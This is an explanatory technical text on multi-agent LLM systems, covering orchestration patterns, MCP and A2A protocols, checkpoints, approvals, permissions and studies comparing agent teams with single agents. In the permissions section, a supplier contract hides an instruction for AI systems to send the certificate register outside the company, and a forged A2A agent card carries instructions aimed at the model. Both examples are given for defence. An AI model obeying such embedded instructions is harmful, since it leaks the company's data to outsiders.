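A developer can also run the orchestrating model in an agent loop and give it a tool for starting workers. Claude Code's subagents work this way. Claude summarises the task in a message to the subagent, which starts without access to the earlier conversation. The subagent uses its own tools and returns only its result, which keeps search output and file contents out of the main context. This saves less context when the results are long, since Claude has to read them all. Each subagent can have its own permissions, so the company could give only one of them access to the register.

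This arrangement is more flexible than the pseudocode, because the model could start an extra worker to look for amendments. But it no longer guarantees that the missing contract 23 will be detected, because no code forces the model to check.

In the summer of 2026, the Codex app also began letting one thread start other threads and send them messages. Groth used this to set up an orchestrator for each project, which must never build anything itself. It creates a thread for each piece of work, collects the threads' questions and brings them to him. He later moved the system to Claude Code and added an orchestrator above the others, which sends new work to the right project and follows up on stalled work. Groth now gets one daily summary instead of checking a dozen threads.

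### Handoff

A handoff transfers the whole conversation to another agent, which takes over and may deal with the user directly. When an orchestrator delegates instead, it gets a result back and remains in charge.

In one pattern in Microsoft's Agent Framework, agents transfer control to one another without a central orchestrator. The developer declares which transfers are allowed, and for each one the framework gives the agent a tool with a description of when to use it. The agent transfers control by calling that tool, and the next agent receives the full transcript. If an agent finishes its turn without calling one of these tools, control returns to the user by default.

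Microsoft's example is a shop with four agents, for triage, orders, returns and fraud. Triage can hand over to orders or returns, and these two can hand over to each other or back to triage. Only returns can pass a case to fraud, and fraud can't pass it on. The developer has allowed seven of the twelve possible transfers. If a developer declares no transfers, the framework's Python version lets every agent hand over to every other, whereas the .NET version permits only declared transfers.

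Handoff would suit the company once suppliers start answering its letters. A triage agent could pass a supplier's question about insurance cover to a specialist agent, which could continue the conversation without sending every reply back through triage. Handoff is a poor choice for the original check because only one agent is active at a time, and the 40 contracts can be checked independently.

### Group chat and the Magentic ledger

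In a group chat, several agents contribute to one conversation, and a rule or a manager determines who speaks next. Microsoft (2025) describes agents for different departments discussing a business proposal while a manager agent moderates and involves a person when necessary. *Magentic workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*, a developer's blog post, explains that developers can write a function to select the speaker. The company might use a group chat when a contract's insurance clause is ambiguous. One agent could quote the contract, another could argue for a narrower reading, and a third could propose wording for the letter. For 40 routine checks, a shared conversation would mostly fill each agent's context with other agents' contracts.

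Magentic is a more elaborate version of group chat. A manager makes a plan, chooses an agent, gives it an instruction and evaluates progress after each round. It keeps a written record of the facts it has found and the plan, and answers a fixed set of questions in a progress ledger. For a team with one agent that reads contracts and another that searches the register, the ledger might look like this partway through:

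| Question | Manager's entry |
|---|---|
| Has the team satisfied the request? | No |
| Is the team in a loop? | Yes: the searcher keeps looking for "Northgate Packaging" |
| Is the team making progress? | No |
| Who acts next? | The contract reader |
| With what instruction? | Return the supplier number from contract 17 |

The software counts consecutive rounds without progress. When the count exceeds a maximum, the manager resets the run and makes a new plan. The developer can also limit the number of rounds and resets. An example in Microsoft's documentation allows ten rounds, three stalled rounds and two resets. With the ten-round limit, a manager that assigned one contract per round would leave 30 unread, so it would have to assign them in batches or the developer would have to raise the limit.

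A person can review the plan before the agents start. When the documentation was written, this review was on by default in .NET but not in Python. Microsoft recommends Magentic for open-ended tasks with no solution path known in advance, but warns that its performance is untested outside the original system, Magentic-One, which had four highly specialised agents. For the contract check, whose steps are mostly known, the ledger probably wouldn't help enough to justify the extra calls.

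### How frameworks express the patterns

The patterns differ mainly in who chooses the next agent and what that agent receives.

| Pattern | Who chooses the next agent | What it receives | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | The developer's code | Earlier output | The last stage finishes |
| Parallel workers | The developer's code, which starts them together | Its part, or the same question as the others | Code has combined the outputs |
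| Orchestrator with workers | The orchestrator | A brief | The orchestrator finishes, or a check in code succeeds |
| Handoff | The active agent | The full transcript | An agent finishes without handing over |
| Group chat | A rule or a manager | The shared conversation | A limit, or the manager's decision |
| Magentic | The manager, using its ledger | An instruction and the shared context | The manager judges the request satisfied, or the run reaches a limit |

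Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable versions of five patterns in Python and .NET: sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and Magentic. A developer chooses a pattern and lists the agents, and the framework builds a graph of components that do the work, linked by connections that carry messages between them. Developers who need a different arrangement can build the graph themselves.

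Other frameworks offered many of the same options in 2025, under different names. In LangGraph, developers defined a graph of steps and the data those steps shared. OpenAI's Agents SDK supported handoffs and let one agent call another as a tool. CrewAI offered a fixed sequence or a hierarchy under a manager, and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) included ready-made components for sequences, parallel work and loops. Developers who have chosen a framework therefore still have to choose a pattern, and the company could probably implement build D in any of them.

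Anthropic distinguishes its options for dividing work among agents partly by who coordinates the work. With subagents, Claude delegates within one conversation. With agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, Claude plans for a group of workers and supervises them. The user can also hand out independent tasks and check on them later.

Claude can also write a program that orchestrates the subagents, which is called a dynamic workflow. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes this program as a script that the user can run again. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, one script can run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. For the contract check, Claude could write something like the pseudocode above, including the step that compares findings with file names. The company would get a flexible plan written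 for this particular task, and the loop wouldn't depend on the model remembering contract 23.

Dynamic workflows also complicate the distinction between builds B and C. The script fixes the order of steps while it runs, as in a workflow, but a model wrote it for the task at hand. The developer may therefore know no more about the steps beforehand than with an ordinary agent. An employee can still read the script before it runs and see, for instance, whether it checks that all 40 contracts have a finding.

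## How agents share information and recover from failures

A script can start a hundred subagents, but each begins with only the context the script gives it. Suppose in build D the second worker finds a clause in contract 17 requiring any notice about insurance to go to Northgate Packaging's parent company. The fourth worker, which has Northgate's other contract, number 34, has no access to this clause, even though both workers run the same model. The model doesn't change during the run, so whatever one worker reads is only in that worker's context until software copies it elsewhere.

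### Four ways to pass on a finding

The most complete method is to give the fourth worker the second worker's full history. That adds about 100,000 tokens of contracts, which the harness sends again on each of the fourth worker's 21 turns. The extra 2.1 million input tokens cost $16.80 at Claude Fable 5.2's price if the provider caches none of them. The history is certain to include the notice clause, but it also includes nine irrelevant contracts, and a model is more likely to overlook a clause in a long context. The fourth worker also has to wait for the second to finish, so the two can no longer run in parallel.

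A summary is far cheaper. At 50 tokens per contract, the second worker's ten findings add 10,500 tokens over the same 21 turns and cost about 8 cents. But the worker may write "contract 17: expired 30 September" and omit the notice clause, because its brief was about dates. The fourth worker can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. The orchestrator can ask for a notice address in the second worker's brief, but only if somebody thinks of it beforehand. A good compromise is a short finding that also gives the file name and clause number, so another agent can open the original.

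Workers can also write their findings to shared state, such as a table or a file. The fourth worker then fetches only Northgate's record. The record is tiny, but fetching it takes a turn, and near the end of the run one turn resends up to 100,000 tokens of the worker's own contracts, at a cost of 80 cents without reuse. When this method fails, it is typically because the worker never fetches the record. The record may also be out of date, or the table may have no column for a notice address.

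With messages, the second worker sends the information about the clause directly to the fourth. This works well if the sender can identify which workers need the information. Otherwise, it has to send every finding to every other worker. Sending 40 findings to three other workers takes 120 deliveries, most of them useless to the recipient. A message can also arrive too late, after the fourth worker has reported.

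Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that messages between language models also have no guaranteed format, and that their meaning can drift from one agent to the next without an obvious error at any step. For example, "no renewal in the register" might become "not renewed" and then "uninsured", although Northgate may have renewed without telling the company.

### Blackboards and conflicting writes

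Shared state has a long history in AI. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, around a shared store of hypotheses called a blackboard. Separate modules handled different parts of the problem, such as proposing words from syllables or predicting which word could come next. The modules communicated through the blackboard rather than calling one another. Each responded to changes there by adding or revising hypotheses, and a scheduler chose which module ran next.

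Linda, a system for coordinating parallel programs that David Gelernter described in 1985, also let processes cooperate through a shared space without naming each other. A process that takes an item from the space removes it in a single step, so two processes can't take the same one. The choreographed version of build D needs this guarantee when its workers claim contracts from a shared list.

Updating a record is harder than claiming one. Suppose the table has one record per supplier, listing that supplier's expired contracts, and two workers update Northgate's record at almost the same time.

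| Step | Second worker | Fourth worker | List in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the empty list | | Empty |
| 2 | | Reads the empty list | Empty |
| 3 | Writes "17" | | 17 |
| 4 | | Writes "34" | 34 |

Both workers acted correctly on what they had read, but contract 17 has disappeared. Neither gets an error message, so neither has a reason to try again.

A merge rule prevents this by combining updates instead of replacing one with another. Here the rule could take the union of the two lists, {17} ∪ {34} = {17, 34}, which gives the same result in either order and even if one update arrives twice. But if one worker reports that Northgate is insured and the other reports that it isn't, a union can't resolve the contradiction. The developer then needs a different rule, such as keeping the certificate with the latest expiry date or sending the case to an employee.

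A lock makes the fourth worker wait until the second has finished reading and writing. Because a model can take many seconds to produce an output, holding a lock during its turn can delay the other workers, and a worker that crashes may never release it. It is usually better for code to hold the lock only briefly and give it an expiry time. Alternatively, the table can number each version of a record and reject any update based on an old version. The fourth worker would then get an error, read the record again and add its finding to the new list.

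Workers with separate copies don't interfere with each other until somebody combines the copies. Build D already works this way, since each worker returns its own report and code groups the findings by supplier. Coding agents often do the same with separate copies of a program's files. Some conflicts are easy to miss when the copies are combined. If two workers each drafted a letter to Northgate, one allowing 14 days for a reply and the other 30, code could merge the two folders without difficulty and the company would have two incompatible letters.

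### The Model Context Protocol

A worker reaches the certificate register or a shared table through a tool, which someone has to connect to the harness. Connecting five harnesses to eight tools could take 40 custom connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, reduces this to 13 implementations, one for each harness and each tool. Anthropic created MCP and in 2025 donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

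An MCP server offers tools, and a client in the harness requests the list and makes it available to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the client sends it to the server. In the format given in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a search of the register and its result could look like this, with some required metadata omitted:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
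 "params": {"name": "search_register",
            "arguments": {"supplier_number": "S-0417"}}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Expired 2026-09-30. No renewal."}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The protocol separates errors a model can probably fix from those it probably can't. A search without the supplier number, as in the second turn of the original example, returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem. A call to a tool that doesn't exist returns a protocol error, which the client doesn't have to show to the model.

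The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it and any copy of the server can answer. A server that needs to keep data between calls can return an identifier, called a handle, for the model to include in later calls. For example, a tool that creates a batch of letters could return a batch number. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) argues that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. However, compaction can delete the handle along with the rest of the history.

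Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers should list their tools in a consistent order, because an inconsistent order stopped an early version of Codex from reusing earlier work. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month. The MCP roadmap sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version.

### Agent2Agent

If the company wants to ask Northgate's insurer about the policy, it may have to deal with an agent that the insurer runs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for giving work to an agent whose model, tools and memory the client can't inspect. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates to another. The insurer's agent might well use MCP to query its own database, but the company would see only the answer.

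Following the steps that Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes, the exchange might go like this:

1. The company's software fetches the insurer's agent card from a standard address on the insurer's website. The card lists the agent's skills, such as confirming cover, and the ways a client can log in.
2. The company's agent logs in and sends a message asking whether Northgate's liability policy is in force.
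3. The insurer's agent creates a task with its own identifier and marks it as "working".
4. It needs the policy number, so it changes the status to "input required" and requests the number.
5. The company's agent replies with the policy number and the task's identifier.
6. The insurer's agent marks the task as "completed" and attaches the result: cover ended on 30 September 2026, with no renewal.

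By default, the A2A call that sends a message doesn't return until the task finishes or needs something from the client. Ghumare warns that this works for a five-second answer, but the connection may time out before a twenty-minute job finishes. The client can instead request an immediate response and then check the status periodically, keep a stream open, or give the other agent a web address for notifications. MCP now has an optional extension for long-running tasks too, so slow tool calls are starting to resemble A2A tasks.

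Eon, which makes a cloud data platform, put three of its assistant's specialist agents behind the A2A protocol and left about twenty others inside one service, where a simple function call was enough. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon would choose A2A again, but found that the protocol had no standard place to state who was asking a question. Eon's agents needed to know this because the meaning of "active customer" could depend on the user's team and region. Eon put the user's identity into a field meant for grouping conversations. This worked only because Eon controlled both ends, so a company whose agent talks to an insurer's agent couldn't rely on it.

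The agent card is also a security risk, because the client sends work to the address on the card and the card's text goes into a model's context. A forged card could copy the insurer's description and change only the address, or include instructions aimed at the company's model. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card and check the signature. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The company still has to decide whether to trust the key's holder.

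Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. In August 2026 the protocol joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Rijo lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November, with 1.1 as a release candidate. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phones' built-in assistant to agents inside apps. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, but Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it.

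### Checkpoints and retries

Suppose the company's server restarts after three of build D's four workers have reported. If the findings were only in memory, the whole run has to start again, which takes 85 model calls (one to write the briefs and 21 for each of the four workers). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state from which software can resume. If the code saves a checkpoint after each report, only the fourth worker has to start over, which takes 21 calls. Saving each worker's context after every turn would reduce the loss to a single turn.

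Ghumare notes that A2A's software kits keep tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them. Developers can easily miss this because everything works in a demonstration. They can switch to a database, but they must also store the clients' notification addresses there. Otherwise a task could survive a restart and finish without the client being notified.

Many failures need only a retry. If each of build D's 92 model calls has an independent 2% chance of failing because of a network fault or an overloaded server, the chance that none fails is 0.98⁹², or about 16%. If the code tries each call up to three times, a call fails for good only 0.02³ of the time, and the whole run succeeds with probability

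(1 − 0.02³)⁹² ≈ 99.9%.

In practice, failures are often correlated. If the provider is down for ten minutes, three attempts within a second will all fail, so the code should wait longer before each new attempt. Repeating a request unchanged also won't help if the request is wrong, as with a search that has no supplier number.

### Sending a letter only once

Repeating an action can do harm, unlike repeating a search. Suppose build D has permission to send letters and calls a mail service to send one to Northgate. The service sends the letter, but its confirmation is lost. The harness can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it tries again, Northgate gets two letters, perhaps with different deadlines. A payment tool with the same fault would pay twice.

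Restoring a checkpoint can cause the same problem. It restores the program's state but doesn't undo the program's outside actions, so a run that resumes from just before the letter was sent will send it again.

The usual protection is a unique request number, often called an idempotency key. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The harness chooses the number before the first attempt, saves it in the checkpoint, and uses it for every retry. The mail service keeps a log of the numbers it has received:

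```
send_letter(number, letter):
    in one indivisible step:
        if number is in the log:
            return its status          # "sent" or "unknown"
        record number as "unknown"
    deliver(letter)
    record number as "sent"
    return "sent"
```

If the service recorded the number only after delivering the letter, a crash between the two steps would leave no trace of the letter, and the next attempt would send a second one. Because the service records the number first, a crash leaves the status as "unknown", and an employee can check whether the letter was sent. This design risks sending no letter in order to avoid sending two, which is probably the right choice for a complaint about insurance but might not be for an urgent safety warning.

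The number has to identify the letter and stay the same across attempts. Code could build it from the supplier number and the date of the contract check. The identifier that MCP attaches to each request won't work, because a client must use a new one when it repeats a call to supply missing input. If the model made up the number, it could also produce a different one on the second attempt.

A2A requires an agent to attempt each notification at least once and allows duplicates, so the company's software also has to recognise a second notice that the insurer's task is complete as a duplicate. An MCP server can label a tool as safe to repeat, but under the protocol, clients must not rely on this label unless they trust the server.

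### Limits on time and money

A shared budget limits the whole run, which a limit on each worker can't do when subagents start their own subagents. But a shared budget can have the same problem as Northgate's record. Suppose $2 is left and four workers are about to make calls that cost 80 cents each. If they all check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough money, and together they spend $3.20. The code should deduct the highest possible cost before each call starts, then return whatever the call didn't use.

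When a client reaches its time limit and stops waiting for the insurer's agent, the agent may continue working and charging for it. The client also has to cancel the task, and A2A provides an operation for this. The client should also save the findings it already has, so that if a run reaches its limit after 35 of 40 contracts, the company still gets 35 findings and a list of the five remaining contracts.

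### Pauses for approval

Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol can't make a harness allow this. In build D, the code can save a checkpoint before sending each letter, then stop until an employee responds. The employee may take three days, and the run shouldn't depend on a server staying up that long.

Approval should apply to a particular letter, so if the model rewrites a draft after the employee approves it, the harness should request approval again. The simplest way to prevent unapproved changes is for code to store the approved text and send exactly that, without calling the model in between. The code should also search the register again before sending, because Northgate may have renewed its insurance while the letter was awaiting approval.

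An A2A agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can mark its task as "authorisation required". If its client is an agent working for someone else, the client can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Marking the task this way doesn't authorise anything, and an approval for one step doesn't automatically cover later ones. Ghumare adds that credentials should be sent through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read a password included in the messages.

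### Permissions for each agent

Build D's workers need to read files and search the register, but they don't need to send letters. If only the final step has access to the mail service, a worker that misreads its brief can't write to a supplier. The harness or the tool's server has to enforce this, since an instruction such as "do not send letters" only makes a worker less likely to send one. An MCP server can offer each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials allow. MCP's roadmap still lists agent identity and delegation as work to be done, including how to give subagents less authority than the agent that started them.

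One agent can influence another even when they have separate permissions. Suppose a supplier's contract contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to send the whole certificate register to an outside address. A worker can't send anything, but it might copy the instruction into its report, and the model that drafts the letters might follow it. Build D could limit the damage by having code take recipients' addresses from the company's own records and accept only certain fields from the workers' reports.

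### A record of the run

A trace records each call to a model or tool, with its input, result, time and cost, and which agent started it. Suppose Northgate complains that the letter went to the wrong address. The letter alone wouldn't show why, but the trace might show that the second worker read the notice clause and then left it out of its summary. The company should then change the format of the summary, since a better tool for reading contracts wouldn't have prevented the error.

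The trace becomes harder to follow when work leaves the company. Ghumare describes a request that crosses an A2A boundary to an agent that uses MCP servers, with each layer keeping a separate record. The company can connect these records by using A2A's task identifiers throughout its own, but it still won't see how the insurer's agent reached its answer. Eon had a similar problem when its agents returned a figure without its source, which a second person couldn't check, so it wrote an extension to A2A to carry information about where answers came from. The company could ask the insurer to include the policy number and the date of its database search in the result.

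### What code guarantees

The guarantees in this table assume that the code is correct and the services it relies on behave as specified.

| Function | Ordinary code can guarantee that | A model's judgement still affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | A finding arrives unchanged | What the finding includes and whether the recipient uses it |
| Shared state | No update silently erases another | Which of two contradictory findings is right |
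| Checkpoints | Saved work survives a restart | Whether the saved work was correct |
| Retries | The code repeats a failed call a set number of times | How to correct a faulty call |
| Request numbers | One number never produces two letters | Whether a second letter with a new number is needed |
| Limits | No new call starts after the budget runs out | Whether the calls were worth their cost |
| Approval | No letter goes out without a recorded yes | When to ask, if the developer leaves that to the model |
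| Permissions | An agent can't use a tool it lacks | How it uses the tools it has |
| Trace | Every call leaves a record | Whether the model's stated reasons are accurate |

Some safeguards rely on both code and a model's judgment. Claude Code's auto mode always runs a check before an action. Code can guarantee that the check runs, but a model performs it and can be wrong.

Developers can often move part of a task from the model to the code. An MCP tool can declare a required format for its results, and build D could similarly reject any worker's finding that lacks an entry for the notice address. The second worker could then no longer omit the field, but it could still enter "none".

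## When several agents do better than one

Code can guarantee that build D accounts for all 40 contracts, but not that its four workers check them better than the single agent in build C. Several workers can read at the same time, keep their contexts short and check one another's findings. They also use tokens on messages, leave details out of reports and make conflicting assumptions. Early evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks was hard to interpret, because teams could usually use far more tokens than the single agents they outperformed.

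### Two views from June 2025

In June 2025 two companies that build agents gave nearly opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts subagents, which each explore part of the question in their own context. On the company's internal research test, a team of Claude Opus 4 and several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%.

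Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams of agents used about 15 times as many. On a web research test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Much of the teams' advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, which separate contexts made convenient.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's actions will make conflicting ones. In its example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both subagents the full original task doesn't prevent the mismatch, because each settles on a style only while working. Cognition recommended using a single agent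 with one continuous context.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that teams are a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies, including most coding. Writing a program requires many more unwritten decisions than looking up facts does. The contract check involves both kinds of work. Four workers can safely look up expiry dates, but if each also drafted letters, they might choose different deadlines and tones.

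### How errors add up

A letter to Northgate Packaging depends on five steps: finding the insurance clause, reading the date, copying the supplier number, searching the register and interpreting the certificate. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

If a task has five steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 77% of the time, whether one agent or five perform the steps. But if a team also has to pass on a report partway through, and the report is right 95% of the time, the success rate falls to about 74%.

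A checker can more than make up for this. Suppose it catches 80% of the errors at each step, never rejects a correct result, and the agent always fixes what it catches. Then

(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8)⁵ = 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%.

Suppose that half the errors come from wording that leads the worker and the checker to the same mistake. The checker then catches 80% of only the other half, and the result is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The shared errors remove about half the benefit of checking. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weaker check than a search of the register, because the search's errors have different causes.

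Correlation between errors at different steps has the opposite effect. If the agent fails at every step on the same 5% of contracts and makes no errors on the rest, 95% of its letters are correct even without a checker.

Some errors are much easier to correct than others. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into a chain of dependent calculations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out, and ran each kind of fault 30 times. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation by hand and always reached the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it succeeded in 30% of runs. It never succeeded when the fault was a corrupted earlier result, two conflicting outputs or an action taken too early. Retrying did not help, because the fault was still there on the next attempt.

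The hidden faults also spread, spoiling an average of 0.9 later stages in a chain of three and 4.7 in a chain of seven. That growth is partly built into the test, since one wrong number makes every sum that uses it wrong. But the difference between visible and hidden faults persisted when the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan approval, and when they repeated the original test with two other Claude models. In the contract check, a missing supplier number produces an error message that a worker can act on, while another supplier's number produces a plausible certificate that every later step accepts.

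### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs. In the independent design, agents worked alone and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed workers and checked their results. In the decentralised design, peers debated. The hybrid design had an orchestrator and some contact between peers. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and task set, with the same tools and prompts. Teams and single agents had the same maximum number of iterations in total, so each team member had fewer than a single agent.

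The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task set | Single agent's success | Orchestrator with workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
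| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Debating peers did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all designs and task sets, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

The logs help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one worker could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

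*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) concludes that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. Teams of peer agents did better than a single agent that already completed 62.9% of office tasks, while orchestrated teams did worse than a single agent on command-line work, where the single agent completed only 34.4%.

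The statistical support is also weaker than it looks, because the 260 results come from only six task sets. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, a single agent's success still predicted a team's success, but this mainly shows that tasks that are hard for one agent are hard for several. The term for extra agents becoming less useful as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant. However, the threshold correctly predicted whether extra agents would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work.

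Coordination added many turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, an orchestrated team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The single agent also achieved about three times as many successes per token as the orchestrated team.

### Giving both sides the same tokens

Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls. If they do better than a single call, the cause may be the discussion or the nine extra calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) checked nine published studies for this problem by comparing teams with repeated sampling, in which one model answers several times without discussion and software combines the answers. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons for which the studies also reported a repeated-sampling result. In 53 of those, the team's advantage disappeared when it was compared with repeated sampling instead.

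In one of the nine studies, five agents answered separately and then debated. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, but a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate looked useful when compared only with a single answer, even though it took more computation than the vote and made the results worse.

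A fair comparison also has to count what the agents read. If a fraction *r* of the tokens in an ordinary call is the answer and the rest is the prompt, *K* agents that debate for *T* rounds, reading only the previous round's answers, use as many tokens as

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (*r* = ½), *k* is 10 + 10 = 20. The debate should therefore face a vote among 20 answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, debate scored 1.5 percentage points below voting at equal token cost.

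A simple model from the same paper explains how discussion can make a good group worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability *a*, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is positive only while *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 20% and *b* = 10%, the turning point is two thirds. A group that starts out 50% right improves to 55%, while one that starts at 80% drops to 76%. Real agents won't have fixed switching probabilities, but the model fits the tendency for discussion to help less when a single agent is already good.

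Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a reason from information theory to expect little from passing messages. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent could read, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A worker's summary of contract 17 can't reveal more about Northgate's insurance than the contract does. So a single agent that makes perfect use of *C* can always do at least as well as the team. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and a team with short contexts may then recover information that a single agent overlooks.

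One study compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving each the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the best team led by 37.0% to 29.0%. At every budget above 100, the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best. The study did not equalise the tokens used for prompts or final answers, and doing so would probably have favoured the single agent further.

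Messages can add information when each agent starts with different evidence. In tests of this kind, *TeamGym* (2026) found that team success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% as the limit on each message increased from 32 to 128 tokens, with no further gain at 256. But agents don't always use the evidence they have to share. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a question among debating agents, the agents did worse than with irrelevant messages, and worse than guessing among the four options.

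A fair comparison equalises tool calls and retrieved text as well as tokens. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that many teams also had more of one or the other than the single agents they beat. They tested five ways of coordinating one Claude model on forecasts for 100 prediction markets, giving each the same information. No difference between any two of the five was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

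### Teams that build on each other's progress

Long tasks with a reliable score suit teams much better. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), identical agents posted their results and failures to a shared workspace, without a manager or fixed roles. They were tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. Five communicating copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate copies. Matching the team took 33 separate copies and 4.9 times as many tokens.

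The team did better than a single agent given more time. On one game, the team finished every level in 65% of runs, while a single agent with five times the usual number of actions peaked at 10%. But when five agents had to split one agent's normal allowance of actions, they did worse than the single agent. Each agent needs enough resources to discover something before sharing discoveries can help.

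In one packing problem, agents shared a method for fitting irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most filled squares, but its implementation was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made a thorough search fast enough to use. A third extended the rule to also count contact with the rectangle's walls. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working separately.

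Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared ways to organize 100 agents. The agents were copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, from writing code for graphics chips to formal proofs. Ten teams of ten, scored by the best team's result, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

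The reason is a trade-off between the quality of each attempt and the number of attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts averages

μ + σ*a*<sub>*N*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*N*</sub> is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts

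52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 for the best of 100 agents,

79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams.

One team of 100 agents doesn't get this benefit, because it makes only one attempt. Scores also fell on all four tasks when a single team grew from 64 to 100 agents. The formula correctly predicted, for 9 of the 12 tasks, whether teams would beat separate agents.

Wang and colleagues added a manager to these teams on three tasks, and the teams did worse on all three. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. This is consistent with the large gain from an orchestrator in financial analysis, where the workers studied different things. In the optimisation tasks, every agent worked on the same problem and might need a colleague's discovery straight away. Build D's workers have little to share with one another before they report, so an orchestrator should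 delay them less.

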